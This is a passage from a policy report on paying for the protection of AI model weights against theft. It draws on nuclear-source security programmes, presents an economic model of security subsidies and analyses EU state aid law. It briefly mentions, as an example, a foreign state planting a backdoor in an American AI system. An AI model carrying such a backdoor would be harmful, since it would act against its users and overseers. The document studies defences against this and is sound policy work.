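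GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2012) describes what auditors saw at 26 hospitals and other medical facilities. At one, the combination to the blood bank's lock was written on the door frame. Another kept an irradiator on a wheeled pallet down the hall from a loading dock, and had passed its latest security inspection. A safety officer at a large university hospital did not know how many people could reach the radioactive sources without an escort, but thought it was at least 500. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the radioactive material, required hospitals to secure it but let them choose how. At many sites, the person responsible for security had a background in radiation safety or building management and little security experience.

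In 2008 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons and works against their spread, started a voluntary programme of security upgrades that went beyond the Commission's rules. NNSA first assessed a site's security and designed the improvements. The hospital then signed a statement accepting responsibility for later upkeep. NNSA paid for installation and for maintenance during a warranty period of three to five years. The upgrades could include iris scanners, motion detectors, remote monitoring, and kits fitted inside the machine to make the source harder to remove.

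By March 2012 NNSA had spent $105 million and finished upgrading 321 of the 1,503 sites it had identified, at an average of $317,800 each. About 72 percent of the money went to private contractors who supplied and installed the equipment. NNSA expected to complete the remaining sites by 2025, at a total cost of $608 million. GAO visited 16 places that had received upgrades or were about to, and officials at 11 of them said the programme had improved their security. The Commission's rules did not require the new equipment, and some hospitals had very little before, so the sites probably would not have bought much of it without the programme.

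Fourteen sites turned down NNSA's offer, four of them in large urban areas that NNSA considered high-risk. Management at nine sites wanted no NNSA assistance. Three would not accept the full set of upgrades, and two were either facing bankruptcy or planning to have their sources removed. One hospital that GAO interviewed had refused because of maintenance costs after the warranty expired. NNSA estimated these at about $10,000 a year, but the hospital was under serious budget pressure and considered its existing security adequate. The local police department disagreed and classed it as a high-risk site. A blood bank had declined because it planned to move within three years. It joined the programme after GAO pointed out how vulnerable its irradiator was and contacted NNSA.

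A hospital that accepted the equipment could later neglect it, because the upkeep statement was not legally binding. Nine hospital and law enforcement officials told GAO that this limited the programme's effect. NNSA also kept its security assessments from the Commission's inspectors, because it feared hospitals would be less candid if their answers might reach the regulator. This probably made it easier to recruit volunteers, but the inspectors did not learn what NNSA had found.

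The programme was still voluntary in 2024, according to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024). The Commission had put its security orders into a permanent regulation in 2013 and had made no significant changes since. It had not implemented 11 of the 18 recommendations on radioactive materials that GAO had made to it since 2012. The Commission bases its rules on deaths and direct health effects from radiation, while NNSA also considers evacuation, clean-up and economic loss. Taxpayers therefore still pay for precautions that the Commission doesn't require hospitals to take.

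### Paying owners to give the source up

NNSA found a more lasting solution for machines that use caesium-137, a radioactive material in the form of an easily scattered powder. X-ray machines can also irradiate blood, and they contain nothing that would make a dirty bomb. In 2014 NNSA started the Cesium Irradiator Replacement Project. *Office of Radiological Security*, a presentation by the director of the office that runs the project (Hirsch, 2025), gives its terms. NNSA removes and disposes of the old source for free, a service it values at $500,000 per machine. It also refunds half the price of the X-ray replacement once it is in service.

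In 2018 Congress set a goal of replacing all caesium blood irradiators in the United States by the end of 2027, with owners taking part voluntarily. By July 2025 NNSA had eliminated 373 blood irradiators and 273 research irradiators. Counting machines already under contract for removal, this covered 91 percent of the country's blood irradiators but only 61 percent of its research irradiators. Hirsch doesn't explain the gap, but the congressional goal covers only blood irradiators, and laboratories may also be reluctant to change equipment if they want to compare new results with old ones. In April 2026 South Carolina, where NNSA had been working with facilities since 2017, became the 13th state or territory without high-risk caesium, according to Nuclear News' *Last of Cs-137 irradiators removed from South Carolina* (2026). Hirsch says the American project inspired similar efforts in Britain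 and Switzerland.

Some hospitals would have bought an X-ray machine anyway when the old irradiator wore out, and Hirsch's totals do not separate them from the rest. For those hospitals, the public paid for a purchase they would have made themselves, though perhaps later. But the project avoids several weaknesses of the earlier programmes. Inspectors can count the removed sources, the refund arrives only after the new machine is working, and the hospital no longer has to maintain cameras and alarms to protect the caesium. The hospital also avoids having to pay to dispose of the caesium later.

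### Power companies that pay for their own guards

Owners of commercial nuclear power plants in the United States pay for all of their plants' security themselves, as a cost of producing electricity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires armed guards, barriers and staff screening as a condition of the operating licence, and it tests the guards with mock attacks at least once every three years. Competitors with reactors must meet the same standard, so none gains an advantage by spending less than the rules require.

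British nuclear power stations have armed police from the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, a national force that specialises in protecting nuclear sites. The station operators pay the state for this protection, which they could not lawfully provide themselves because it requires police powers and firearms. An intelligence agency could in principle do the same for an AI developer by screening its staff and charging for the service. The developer would get help that only the state can give, without the public subsidising its shareholders.

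The Commission limits how strong an attack the guards at American plants must be able to defeat. A rule from the 1960s also exempts owners from designing a plant to withstand attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. SL4 and SL5 deal almost entirely with such enemies. The power plant model is therefore a good precedent for making developers pay for protection against criminals and dishonest employees, but a weaker one for making them pay for protection against a major state's intelligence service.

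AI developers also resemble power companies more than they resemble hospitals. Power companies are large businesses whose main product depends on the dangerous material, whereas a blood irradiator is a minor piece of equipment for a hospital with a tight budget. The difference in who pays therefore seems reasonable, and it is a reason not to give rich developers free equipment.

### What carries over to AI developers

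The irradiator project's payment terms would be easy to copy. A donor could refund part of the cost of secure chips or a shielded building after an independent team had tested the work, and pay nothing if the developer never finished. But the incentive would be much weaker than it was for hospitals, to which half the price of an X-ray machine matters, because a leading AI developer can buy its own equipment. The developer also doesn't want to give up its weights, which are its most valuable asset and have no harmless substitute. At most, a donor might persuade it to delete models it no longer uses.

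The Defense Enterprise Fund shows the risk of paying for security and commercial growth out of the same grant. If a government finances a developer's new data centre partly to protect weights and partly to expand national computing capacity, the protection will be harder to measure than the added capacity. A narrower contract for specific defences, with a test attack at the end, would at least show whether the government had got the protection it paid for.

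NNSA's practice of withholding its findings from the regulator would appeal to developers, but it may be hard to reproduce. NNSA wanted only better security from hospitals, whereas the NSA has its own interest in developers' models. A developer therefore has more reason than a hospital did to hide its weaknesses from the agency offering to fix them.

Unlike the hospitals, an AI developer can easily afford maintenance, but its defences will go out of date faster than a camera in a blood bank. During a five-year warranty, the company might replace its models several times and move them to new chips in another building. A donor would have to keep testing and improving the defences for as long as it wanted the protection to last.

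After 321 similar installations, NNSA also knew the average cost and could estimate the cost of the rest. But only a few developers hold the most capable models, and each has its own software and data centres, so the cost of the first SL5 project will be a poor guide to the cost of the second.

A new lock might annoy a hospital's staff, but hospitals were not competing to build better irradiators, so it would not put the hospital behind a rival. New security measures might slow an AI developer enough to lose its lead, and a grant that covers the equipment does not make up for the lost months. The developer may therefore refuse even a free offer. NNSA could tolerate a few refusals because the 14 sites that declined were less than 1 percent of its list. If one of five leading AI developers declines, 20 percent of them remain outside the programme.

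## How much protection a subsidy adds

Public money makes weights safer only if it buys protection that the developer would not have bought anyway. Economists call this extra protection additionality. To estimate it, the government needs to know how much the developer would spend on security without a subsidy, and what the developer will do with its own money after receiving one.

### Why a developer buys too little

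A developer whose weights are stolen may lose customers and its lead over rivals, but much of the damage may fall on other people. Economists call this damage to others an externality, and it gives companies a reason to buy less security than the public needs. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, relies on this argument in a 2025 proposal for a national programme to reach SL5. The proposal, written by a co-author of RAND's report on weights, gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in an American AI system for use in a future war. The backdoor doesn't reduce the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little commercial reason to look for it.

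IFP also argued in its proposal that a developer that invests heavily in security will fall behind rivals that don't. As evidence, it pointed to what companies had promised by 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These plans are more than a year old, but they show what two leading developers chose when nobody forced them to do more.

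Gekker and colleagues add that each further layer of protection costs much more than the last. If so, the shortfall should be small at the lower security levels and largest at SL5.

### A model of security spending

Some simple mathematics shows what the shortfall depends on. Suppose a developer spends s dollars a year on security, and the probability that someone steals its weights that year is

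p(s) = p0 · exp(−s/k)

Here p0 is the probability of theft with no security spending, and k describes how expensive protection is. Every additional k dollars removes about 63 percent of the remaining risk, so later dollars prevent less theft than earlier ones.

Let L be the developer's own loss if the theft happens. The developer wants to minimise its total expected cost, s + p(s)·L. It should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar, which happens when (p0·L/k)·exp(−s/k) = 1. Solving for s gives the private optimum:

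s = k · ln(p0·L/k)

If p0·L is smaller than k, even the first dollar isn't worth spending and the developer buys no security. For society, the loss also includes the harm to everyone else, E. Replacing L with L + E gives the social optimum:

s = k · ln(p0·(L + E)/k)

The following numbers are invented. Let p0 be 0.5, k $200 million, L $4 billion and E $36 billion. The developer then spends about $461 million a year and accepts a 5 percent risk of theft. The best level for society is about $921 million, which reduces the risk to 0.5 percent. At $461 million, one more dollar would save the developer a dollar and save everyone else nine, but the developer has no reason to spend it. (The missing amount is also $461 million, which is a coincidence of these numbers.)

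The shortfall equals k · ln(1 + E/L), so it grows with the ratio of the outside harm (E) to the developer's own loss (L). *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, warns against assuming that a market has failed whenever there is an externality. In the example, if the outside harm were $400 million instead of $36 billion, the shortfall would be only $19 million, which would hardly justify a government programme. The case for a subsidy therefore depends on whether a stolen model could do far more damage to the public than to its owner. That seems plausible for a model that can break into well-defended networks, but much less plausible for one that writes advertisements.

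Nobody knows the true values. The outside harm, E, is the hardest to estimate, but the social optimum is not very sensitive to it. If E were ten times larger, the optimum would rise from $921 million to about $1.36 billion. An error in k matters more, because doubling k doubles the shortfall. The dispute among RAND's experts over SL5 is in effect about whether k has any useful value at that level.

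### Four ways to pay for the difference

A government could get the developer to spend $921 million in any of the four ways below. Each reduces the risk of theft to 0.5 percent, so they differ only in who pays. The last column includes the $180 million a year that the developer gains from the lower risk of theft.

| Instrument | State pays | Developer pays | Developer's net gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
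| Matching grant of 90 percent | $829m | $92m | +$548m |
| Payment for all spending above a verified baseline | $461m | $461m | +$180m |
| Smallest payment the developer would accept | $281m | $641m | 0 |
| Legal requirement (mandate) | 0 | $921m | −$281m |

Under a matching grant, the state pays a fixed share of the developer's security spending. The developer bears only a tenth of the total harm, so it will choose the socially optimal level of spending only if it also pays a tenth of the cost, which requires a 90 percent grant. This is expensive because the grant also applies to the first $461 million, which the developer would have spent anyway. Of the state's $829 million, $368 million replaces the developer's own money.

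Paying only for spending above the baseline avoids this waste. The state could pay even less, because the developer also benefits from the extra protection. The developer would accept $281 million in return for promising to spend the full $921 million. But to find that figure, the state would have to know how much the developer fears theft, which the developer has reason to hide in negotiations.

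A mandate costs the state only the inspections, but leaves the developer $281 million worse off. Gekker and colleagues favour combining funding with rules, including minimum security requirements for all developers and market access only for those that reach a given security level. Liability law could have part of the same effect. If courts made the developer pay for a quarter of the harm to others, it would choose to spend about $696 million on security and the risk would fall to 1.5 percent. But victims would first have to prove that a stolen copy of that particular model had harmed them, which could be very difficult.

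Even the wasteful matching grant is worth its price in this example. It cuts expected harm to outsiders from $1.8 billion to $180 million a year, a saving of $1.62 billion for $829 million of public money. A government that could not verify a baseline or pass a mandate might reasonably accept the waste.

### When a grant adds nothing

Suppose the state gives the developer $300 million without conditions. The grant doesn't change the price of security or the loss from a theft, so the developer still spends $461 million on security and has $300 million more for everything else.

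Even if the developer must spend the grant on security, it can use $300 million to pay for protection it had already planned and cut its own contribution from $461 million to $161 million. Total spending rises only if the grant exceeds $461 million, so a $500 million grant would add only $39 million of protection. Critics of Cooperative Threat Reduction raised the same objection, known as fungibility, about Russia's budget.

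An AI developer would probably put much of the money freed by an unconditional grant into computing power for a more capable model. Suppose the theft of the new model could do outsiders twice as much harm but would cost the developer no more than before. The developer would still accept a 5 percent risk of theft, so the expected harm to outsiders would double from $1.8 billion to $3.6 billion a year. If the developer's own loss also doubled, the developer would spend $139 million more on security and halve the risk, keeping the expected harm at $1.8 billion. An unconditional grant is therefore most dangerous when it speeds up work on models that would do more harm if stolen but are no more valuable to the developer.

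In-kind assistance can be fungible too. Suppose a state agency's warnings halve the risk of theft at every level of spending. The developer could then cut its own spending by $139 million and return to the 5 percent risk it accepted before, though real companies don't adjust their budgets this precisely. The usual remedy for fungibility is a maintenance-of-effort condition, which requires the recipient to keep up its own spending so that public money adds to it rather than replacing it.

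### Evidence from research grants

The closest evidence on displacement comes from government support for companies' research and development (R&D). *Are Subsidies to Business R&D Effective?* (Bajgar and Srholec, 2023) studies a Czech programme that gave out about €340 million between 2011 and 2018. Because independent evaluators scored each proposal, the paper could compare companies that just missed a grant with similar companies that just received one.

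In companies with fewer than 250 employees, the grants increased total research spending, including spending from the companies' own funds, and the increase continued after the project ended. A later version of the study, *Crowding in or Crowding Out?*, estimates that each unit of subsidy led to about 2.5 units of additional research spending. In larger companies, public money replaced private money during the project, and most of the effects faded afterwards. Bajgar and Srholec give a reason that would also apply to a leading AI developer. A large company runs many projects at once, so it can easily apply for a grant to cover one that it would carry out anyway. Small companies also find it harder to raise money elsewhere.

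In *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies*, Ugur and Trushin (2022) found a similar pattern in British data on 43,650 companies from 1998 to 2012. Subsidies did not significantly increase research spending at companies that were large, old or already research-intensive, yet these companies received more than 85 percent of the money. They attribute this partly to companies knowing more about their own research than the funder does, which lets them obtain a subsidy while making less additional effort. The leading AI developers are young, but large and research-intensive, and they know far more about their own defences than a ministry could.

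Averages across many studies are more favorable. *The relative effectiveness of R&D tax credits and R&D subsidies* (Dimos, Pugh and colleagues, 2022) combined 598 published estimates, corrected for the tendency of researchers and journals to publish only significant results, and found that an extra dollar of public support led companies to spend about 7.5 cents more of their own money. So the typical company did not cut its own budget, but it added very little. The paper also found that tax credits generally work less well for small companies than for large ones, which makes the evidence on company size less clear than the Czech and British results suggest.

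Fornaro (2026) is more optimistic. In *The impact of R&D policies*, he reviewed about 20 years of research and concluded that public support generally raises private research spending. Business Finland, a government agency that funds companies' research, paid for the project behind the review, which is a reason for some caution. Two of the findings he reports are useful to any donor. Tax credits that reward only spending above a threshold raise research spending more than credits on all spending, as the model predicts for a payment that starts at a baseline. When China offered tax incentives for research, companies relabelled a significant amount of other spending as research. A developer could likewise present ordinary IT costs as weight security.

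A large company would carry out much of its research without a subsidy because it expects to profit from the results. It can't sell security, but it would probably still pay for much of the protection against criminals and dishonest employees at SL3, so grants for SL3 would risk the displacement seen in large Czech companies. Few businesses would build shielded enclosures against a foreign intelligence service for commercial reasons alone, so grants for those should displace less private spending, although no study of research subsidies can confirm this.

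Evidence from military research is mildly encouraging. Fornaro cites work by Moretti and colleagues which found that government-funded defence research increased private research spending in industries in several rich countries. Public research on secure chips might attract private money in the same way, because chip makers could sell the results to banks and cloud companies, but there is no such market for a guarded building that protects one developer's weights.

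### Baselines, rivals and state secrets

The cheaper subsidies in the table depend on knowing what the developer would have spent without them, which nobody can observe and the developer has a reason to understate. If the developer persuades the donor that it would have spent only $300 million, the payment needed to reach the social optimum rises from $461 million to $621 million.

A donor could use the previous year's accounts instead, but then the developer gains by cutting its security spending before applying. In the example, cutting $100 million for one year raises the risk of theft from 5 to 8.2 percent. The developer saves $100 million but expects to lose $130 million more through theft. That net cost of $30 million is small compared with a larger subsidy in every following year. The expected harm to outsiders rises by almost $1.2 billion. Announcing grants in advance could therefore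 make weights less safe until the money arrives.

Old accounts are also a poor guide for a company that is growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 percent in a single quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). As a developer grows, it has more to lose from a theft and will buy more security even without a subsidy. A baseline fixed at last year's spending would count the extra security spending as an effect of the subsidy.

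Competition further reduces what a developer would spend on security. If each dollar spent on security also cost the developer a dollar in lost progress against its rivals, it would spend only $322 million and accept a 10 percent risk of theft. Even if the state paid the entire security bill, the developer would stop at $461 million because it would still bear the cost of the delays. A grant that covers only the bill therefore can't raise security spending to $921 million. A rule that binds the developer and all its rivals could, because none of them would gain by skipping the security measures, but rivals in other countries might escape the rule.

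IFP suggests another way around this problem, in which the government would develop the tools for SL5 now but developers would install them only when a model became important enough to need them. Developing the tools would not slow anyone down, but using them eventually might, so the approach only postpones the conflict with competition.

Better security at one developer can also divert thieves to another. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) extends Gordon and Loeb's well-known economic model of information security to cover such diversion. If several developers have models of similar ability, a foreign intelligence service that fails at one company can try the next. If a third of the thefts prevented at one developer happen at a rival instead, a subsidy that reduces the first developer's risk by 4.5 percentage points reduces the total risk across developers by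 only three points.

The formula also assumes that enough money can bring the risk as close to zero as anyone likes. In practice, developers can't buy some kinds of protection, such as the test attacks that IFP wants the NSA, the US military's Cyber Command and the CIA to carry out every quarter. Suppose that without such help the risk of theft can't fall below 3 percent. Outsiders then face an expected loss of about $1.1 billion a year however much the developer spends. If state help lowered that floor to 1 percent, it would save them $720 million a year. The developer would have no planned spending on this protection to cut, since it couldn't have bought it. This kind of help is therefore the most likely to add protection, and it costs the state relatively little money.

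### Can developers pay for themselves?

Many people will object that companies this rich should pay for their own security, and Anthropic's accounts support that objection. Nolan reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. The company had also committed about $895 billion to future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of that was due within 12 months. The $921 million in the invented example would be about 1.3 percent of that $70 billion.

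Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one. The company mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts, and its costs also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Excluding those charges and share-based pay, it made an operating profit of roughly $2.6 billion, a margin of 15 percent. The loss reflects how fast the company has chosen to grow and doesn't show that it can't afford better security for its model weights.

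Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes a related argument about regulation in general. Rules that apply only to models trained with enormous computing power affect only companies with enormous resources, and complying costs a small fraction of what development costs.

SL5 might cost far more than the example assumes. IFP estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would require tens of billions of dollars. At $30 billion, one programme would equal more than 40 percent of the computing and infrastructure bill Anthropic faces over 12 months. Much of that money would presumably buy chips, power and buildings that a developer needs with or without SL5, but IFP does not separate out the extra cost of security, which a donor would need to know before paying.

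A developer's private optimum does not depend on its wealth. A rich company with $4 billion to lose spends the same $461 million as a poorer one with the same amount at stake, because the harm to outsiders still costs it nothing. A developer's ability to pay is therefore a good reason to prefer a mandate to a subsidy, but it does not ensure that the developer will protect the public voluntarily. Gekker and colleagues object that it is unfair for companies to bear disproportionate costs for measures that mainly protect national security. Taxpayers do normally pay for defence against foreign states, but the developer chose to build something that those states want to steal, and it keeps the profits.

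The objection is much weaker for small developers. Suppose a start-up has a model as dangerous as the one in the example, but would lose only $400 million if someone stole it. According to the formula, the start-up spends nothing on security and accepts a 50 percent risk of theft, while the socially optimal spending is about $902 million a year. Requiring the start-up to spend that much might bankrupt it. A subsidy would not displace any of the start-up's own spending, but the smallest payment it would accept is about $704 million a year, far more than the $281 million that the larger developer would need for similar protection. Before paying that, a government should ask whether the start-up could keep its weights at a site that is already secure, or whether a company that can't protect such a model should have it.

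## When security funding is an unlawful subsidy

A developer that accepts public money for security may later have to pay it back. In the European Union, a member state normally needs the European Commission's approval before it subsidises a company. Without that approval the aid is unlawful, even if its purpose is good. The Commission has ten years to order the state to recover the aid from the company with interest. The company therefore bears much of the risk that a government will misread the law.

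The rules apply to a member state's money whatever the company's nationality. They would cover French money for a French developer, and Irish money for an American developer that keeps weights in a data centre near Dublin. National security is a good defence for only some kinds of help.

### The parts of the EU test

Article 107 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) prohibits most state aid. The *Commission Notice on the notion of State aid* (2016) explains how the European Commission interprets the article in light of court rulings. Support counts as state aid only if it meets every part of the definition, so the rules don't apply if a government can show that one part is not met.

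The recipient must be an undertaking, meaning any entity that offers goods or services on a market. Its legal form and financing don't matter, so a developer owned by a non-profit foundation still qualifies if it sells access to a chatbot. A university group that trains a model purely for research may fall outside the rules for that work. A model that never leaves an air-gapped SL5 site is a harder case, because no customer can use it. But if the model does research for a company that sells other models, the company would struggle to argue that this work is unrelated to a market.

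The help must also come from state resources. Phedon Nicolaides, a professor of economics and law, explains in his Lexxion review, *Commission Notice on the Notion of State Aid*, that a state uses its resources both when it spends money and when it gives up income, for example by selling land below market value. A free plot on a military base would therefore count, and so presumably would an intelligence officer's working hours. A law that makes developers pay for their own security doesn't count, because the state neither spends money nor gives up income.

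The company must gain a selective advantage. It has an advantage if it gets something it could not have obtained under normal market conditions, or if the state relieves it of a cost inherent in its business. The advantage is selective if only some companies or industries receive it. Private briefings for five AI developers are selective, unlike a security guide that anyone can download. The company gains no advantage if the state charges it the market price. A government that sold its vetting services to developers, as Britain sells armed policing to nuclear power stations, would therefore run little risk under this test if it sold them at that price.

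Finally, the help must threaten to distort competition and affect trade between member states. The European Commission's *Infrastructure analytical grid for airport infrastructure*, a staff working document with no official force, gives small airports with only short domestic flights as an example of a business too local to affect trade. Developers sell the same models across the EU, so their business is not local in this way.

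### Fences at airports

A large security grant to a commercial developer would normally meet all of these conditions. The donor's best defence is that the money pays for a task of the state. Aid rules don't apply when a state exercises public power, and the European Commission gives the army, the police, air traffic control and prisons as examples. Police officers who catch a burglar in a bank, for example, are not subsidising the bank. But if a government introduces market mechanisms into one of these activities, the activity may become economic and the aid rules may apply.

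Airports are the closest comparison to AI developers because they are competing businesses, and the state also has work to do on their premises. In the leading case, public bodies planned to provide €350 million for a new runway at Leipzig-Halle airport in Germany. The EU's General Court ruled in 2011 that building a runway for commercial use is an economic activity, and the Court of Justice upheld this in 2012. But the General Court also annulled the Commission's finding that the whole €350 million was aid, because part of it paid for tasks that belong to the state, such as policing.

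The European Commission has since applied this reasoning to security equipment, including in its 2014 decisions on the French airports of Pau and Nîmes. According to its working document, closed-circuit cameras, fences around the restricted area, and machines that screen passengers and luggage all serve a public task. A state may pay for them without giving aid if the money covers only their cost and doesn't unduly favour one airport over another.

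The condition about favouring matters because countries differ in who pays for airport security. EU aviation security law lets each member state decide whether the state, the airports, the airlines or the passengers pay. If airports normally pay a cost themselves, a government that pays it for one airport may be giving that airport aid, even if the work is a public task. The 2014 guidelines on aid to airports contain the same rule.

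Nicolaides doubts that the Commission has drawn the line between public and private tasks correctly. The Commission also treats firefighting at airports as a public task, yet the owners of factories and large buildings have to provide their own fire protection. He sees no credible argument that putting out a fire is a private task at a chemical factory but a public one at an airport. His objection has some force for model weights, since almost any company could describe its own protection as a service to the nation.

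### Two readings of weight security

A government could argue that it is defending the country when it funds this security. The attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop are mostly foreign states, and stopping foreign intelligence services is traditionally the job of counterintelligence officers and soldiers. The public would suffer much of the harm from a theft, and the developer lacks the legal powers to provide all of the protection itself, just as an airport operator can't arrest a hijacker.

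A rival would answer that the weights are a trade secret, and that companies pay to protect their own trade secrets. Unlike an airport fence, which mainly protects passengers and the public, a weight enclave protects the developer's most valuable property. Banks, drug companies and chip makers also face hackers who work for foreign governments, and they treat defence as a normal business cost. Developers can buy much of what they need, and Thiergart and colleagues wrote even the SL5 requirements for private companies.

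Each argument seems right about a different kind of help. The public-task argument is strongest where a state agency itself does something that no company could lawfully sell, and weakest where the state gives a company money for something that careful companies already buy. The last column of the table is a judgement by analogy with the airport cases.

| Help | Can a developer buy it? | Likely treatment in the EU |
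|---|---|---|
| Classified warnings about foreign spies | No | Public task |
| Checks of job applicants against intelligence files | No | Public task |
| Test attacks by a state agency | In part, since private firms sell similar tests | Uncertain |
| Shielded building and guards for SL5 | Yes, except for guards with police powers | Uncertain |
| Staff and equipment for SL3 | Yes | Ordinary business cost, so aid |
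| Grant for research on secure chips | Yes | Aid, but of a kind the Commission can approve |

It is unclear whether state-run test attacks are an unlawful subsidy, because the European Commission looks at whether other providers would be willing and able to offer a service. The company Irregular already sells such attacks. A government would have to show that its agency tests something commercial testers can't, such as whether the defences hold against unpublished attack tools. If the agency mainly repeated what Irregular does, it would be sparing the developer an ordinary expense.

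A mandate could weaken the government's case for paying. As Nicolaides points out, legislation helps determine which costs are inherent in a business. If a country first required developers to reach SL4 at their own expense and later gave one of them a grant for SL4, the grant would relieve that developer of a cost the law had assigned to it. A member state that combines requirements with funding, as Gekker and colleagues advise, should therefore settle who pays for which level before it passes the law.

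### Splitting the bill

A state doesn't have to prove that all of a developer's security is a public task. If an airport building has both commercial and public uses, the European Commission's working document lets the state fund the public part. The payment may not exceed the net cost of that part, including the cost of capital. The operator must also keep separate accounts so that the money can't subsidize its commercial activities.

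These rules would favour some of the payment methods compared earlier. The developer in the invented example would spend $461 million a year on security for its own reasons, while the best level for society is $921 million. If EU law treated the additional $461 million as the cost of a public task, a payment for spending above a verified baseline could fall outside the aid rules. The 90 percent matching grant would not, because $368 million of it replaces the developer's own money. A strict accountant might also deduct the $180 million that the developer gains from the lower risk of theft, leaving $281 million. This is the legally safest payment and also the smallest the developer would accept, so it would cost taxpayers the least.

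Accountants can separate public from private security costs only if different equipment serves each purpose. A radio-shielded wall protects equally well against a foreign intelligence service and a criminal gang. The funder could count as public only the extra cost of an SL5 building over the SL3 building the developer would otherwise have built. But few developers have built either kind under outside scrutiny, so that figure would depend largely on the developer's own estimate.

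Funding a state-owned site might be another way to avoid the aid rules. Funding for an airport building that serves almost only public tasks can fall outside those rules if commercial use takes up no more than 20 percent of capacity and is either necessary for running the building or closely tied to its main purpose. By analogy, a secure government computing centre could perhaps let a developer use up to a fifth of its machines. The developer might meet the second condition if it used them to help the government test its model, but probably not if it simply trained its next product there.

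### Small sums and block exemptions

When the public-task argument fails, a government can still give aid through an approved route. For very small sums, the de minimis rule lets a member state give one company up to €300,000 over three years without asking the Commission. Companies under common control share one allowance. The ceiling is close to the $317,800 that NNSA spent on the average hospital, so it would cover a modest set of alarms or a short test attack but make no noticeable difference to an SL5 project.

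The General Block Exemption Regulation covers larger sums. It lists categories of aid that a member state may give without prior approval if the aid meets the conditions for its category. The European Commission's *Review of the General Block Exemption Regulation* reports that 69 percent of all active aid measures in 2024 used this exemption.

Estonia has used this exemption from prior approval to subsidise cybersecurity. From 2023, small and medium-sized companies there could get up to €10,000 to have their defences assessed and up to €50,000 to improve them. The state paid at most half of the cost, and the scheme's total budget was €865,000. The European Commission later selected the scheme for a routine check of whether it had followed the rules. Large companies could not apply, so a similar scheme would exclude the leading AI developers.

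The current block exemption expires at the end of December 2026. The Commission published a draft replacement in February and planned to adopt it by the end of the year, so that it could take effect on 1 January 2027. On 28 October, The Guild, an association of research universities, was still asking for changes to the draft in *Universities call for smarter State aid rules to strengthen Europe’s innovation capacity* (2026). The Commission had not announced the adoption by early December, so a government planning a grant for 2027 should wait for the final text.

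The draft is more generous to smaller companies. According to WTS Klient, a Hungarian consultancy, investment in cybersecurity would qualify for a new category of digitalisation aid. The law firm Beauchamps says governments could also subsidise access to the computers of the EU's "AI factories". Both kinds of aid are for small and medium-sized companies and slightly larger ones. They could help a start-up that has a dangerous model, but would probably fall far short of the cost of SL5.

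For a large developer, research aid is the most plausible category. Nicolaides describes the general conditions in Lexxion's *The Draft New GBER*. The company has to apply before it starts the project. A developer that had already ordered its shielded enclosures could therefore not get a grant for them. If a government makes a one-off award to a large company, the aid must also increase the project's scope, its speed or the amount of private money invested in it.

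Some of the conditions fit security work badly. Under the draft, member states must publish every individual award above €100,000. A foreign intelligence service can learn from a published grant for radio shielding which developer is improving its defences, and perhaps when the work will finish. The current regulation also excludes aid conditional on the recipient having its headquarters in the paying country or buying national products. A government therefore can't use it to reserve money for a national champion, or to insist on encryption equipment from a domestic supplier it trusts.

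### Asking the Commission

Aid that fits no exemption needs individual approval. The member state must notify the Commission and may not pay the aid until the Commission has decided. The treaty lets the Commission approve aid that helps an economic activity develop, if the benefits outweigh the damage to competition. A notification for SL5 could rely on the externality argument. The government would have to show that its payment was no larger than necessary, which again requires a baseline for the developer's own spending.

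The Commission can also approve aid for an important project of common European interest, a large joint project that normally involves at least four member states. EU countries have used this route for batteries and microchips. Participants must spread the benefits beyond their own companies and countries, for example by sharing research results. This route would suit the secure weight module, since any developer could use the finished design. It suits a guarded building for a single developer much less well, because the details that would help others should be kept secret.

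A government might instead declare weight security a public service and compensate the developer for it. Under the Court of Justice's 2003 Altmark ruling, the compensation is not aid if the state defines the service clearly, fixes the method of payment in advance and pays no more than the net cost plus a reasonable profit. The state must also either choose the provider by tender or limit the payment to what an efficient company would need. A tender makes no sense when only one company holds the weights, and nobody yet knows what an efficient company would pay for SL5.

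### The defence exception

Article 346 TFEU is the exception governments are most likely to invoke. It lets a member state take the measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, but only in connection with arms, munitions and war material. The Council's 1958 list of these products consists of items such as missiles, warships and military electronics. The measures also must not harm competition in products that are not specifically military.

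A model that writes software for banks and answers schoolchildren's questions is hard to describe as war material. In 2008 the Court of Justice refused to let Italy use the exception for war material to buy helicopters without a tender, because their civilian use was certain and their military use only possible. The case was about public purchasing, but a court could apply the same reasoning to a general-purpose model. A version trained only for the armed forces would be more likely to qualify.

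Another part of Article 346 is probably more useful, because it allows a member state to withhold information if disclosure would harm its essential security interests. A government could notify a grant for a secure building and still refuse to tell the Commission which intelligence reports led to it. Withholding this information doesn't make the grant lawful, though, and the Commission may find it difficult to approve a payment whose reasons it can't examine.

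### Money from outside the EU

EU state aid rules cover only aid from member states, so they do not apply to American help for Anthropic or OpenAI. *Regulation (EU) 2022/2560 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), usually called the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, partly closes this gap. It applies to any company that does business in the EU, wherever it is based. A foreign subsidy is a financial contribution from a non-EU state that benefits such a company and is limited to certain companies or industries. Contributions include services as well as money, so free vetting by an American agency could count.

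Unlike state aid, foreign subsidies are not generally prohibited. The Commission can act only if a subsidy distorts competition in the EU, and it may weigh the damage against any benefits. The law firm McDermott summarises the notification thresholds. The Council of the EU (2022) recorded the €200,000 figure when negotiators agreed on the text.

| Situation | Threshold |
|---|---|
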